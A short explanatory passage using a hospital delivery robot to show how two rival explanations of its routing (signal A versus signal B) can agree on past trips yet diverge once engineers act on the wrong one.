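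Rival explanations that agree today may also disagree once someone acts on them. Suppose the hospital closes the long corridor for repairs, and the engineers disable signal A because they believe it is the only signal that matters. Their explanation has been right on every trip so far, but the next time the battery runs low, signal B will still send the robot down the closed corridor.
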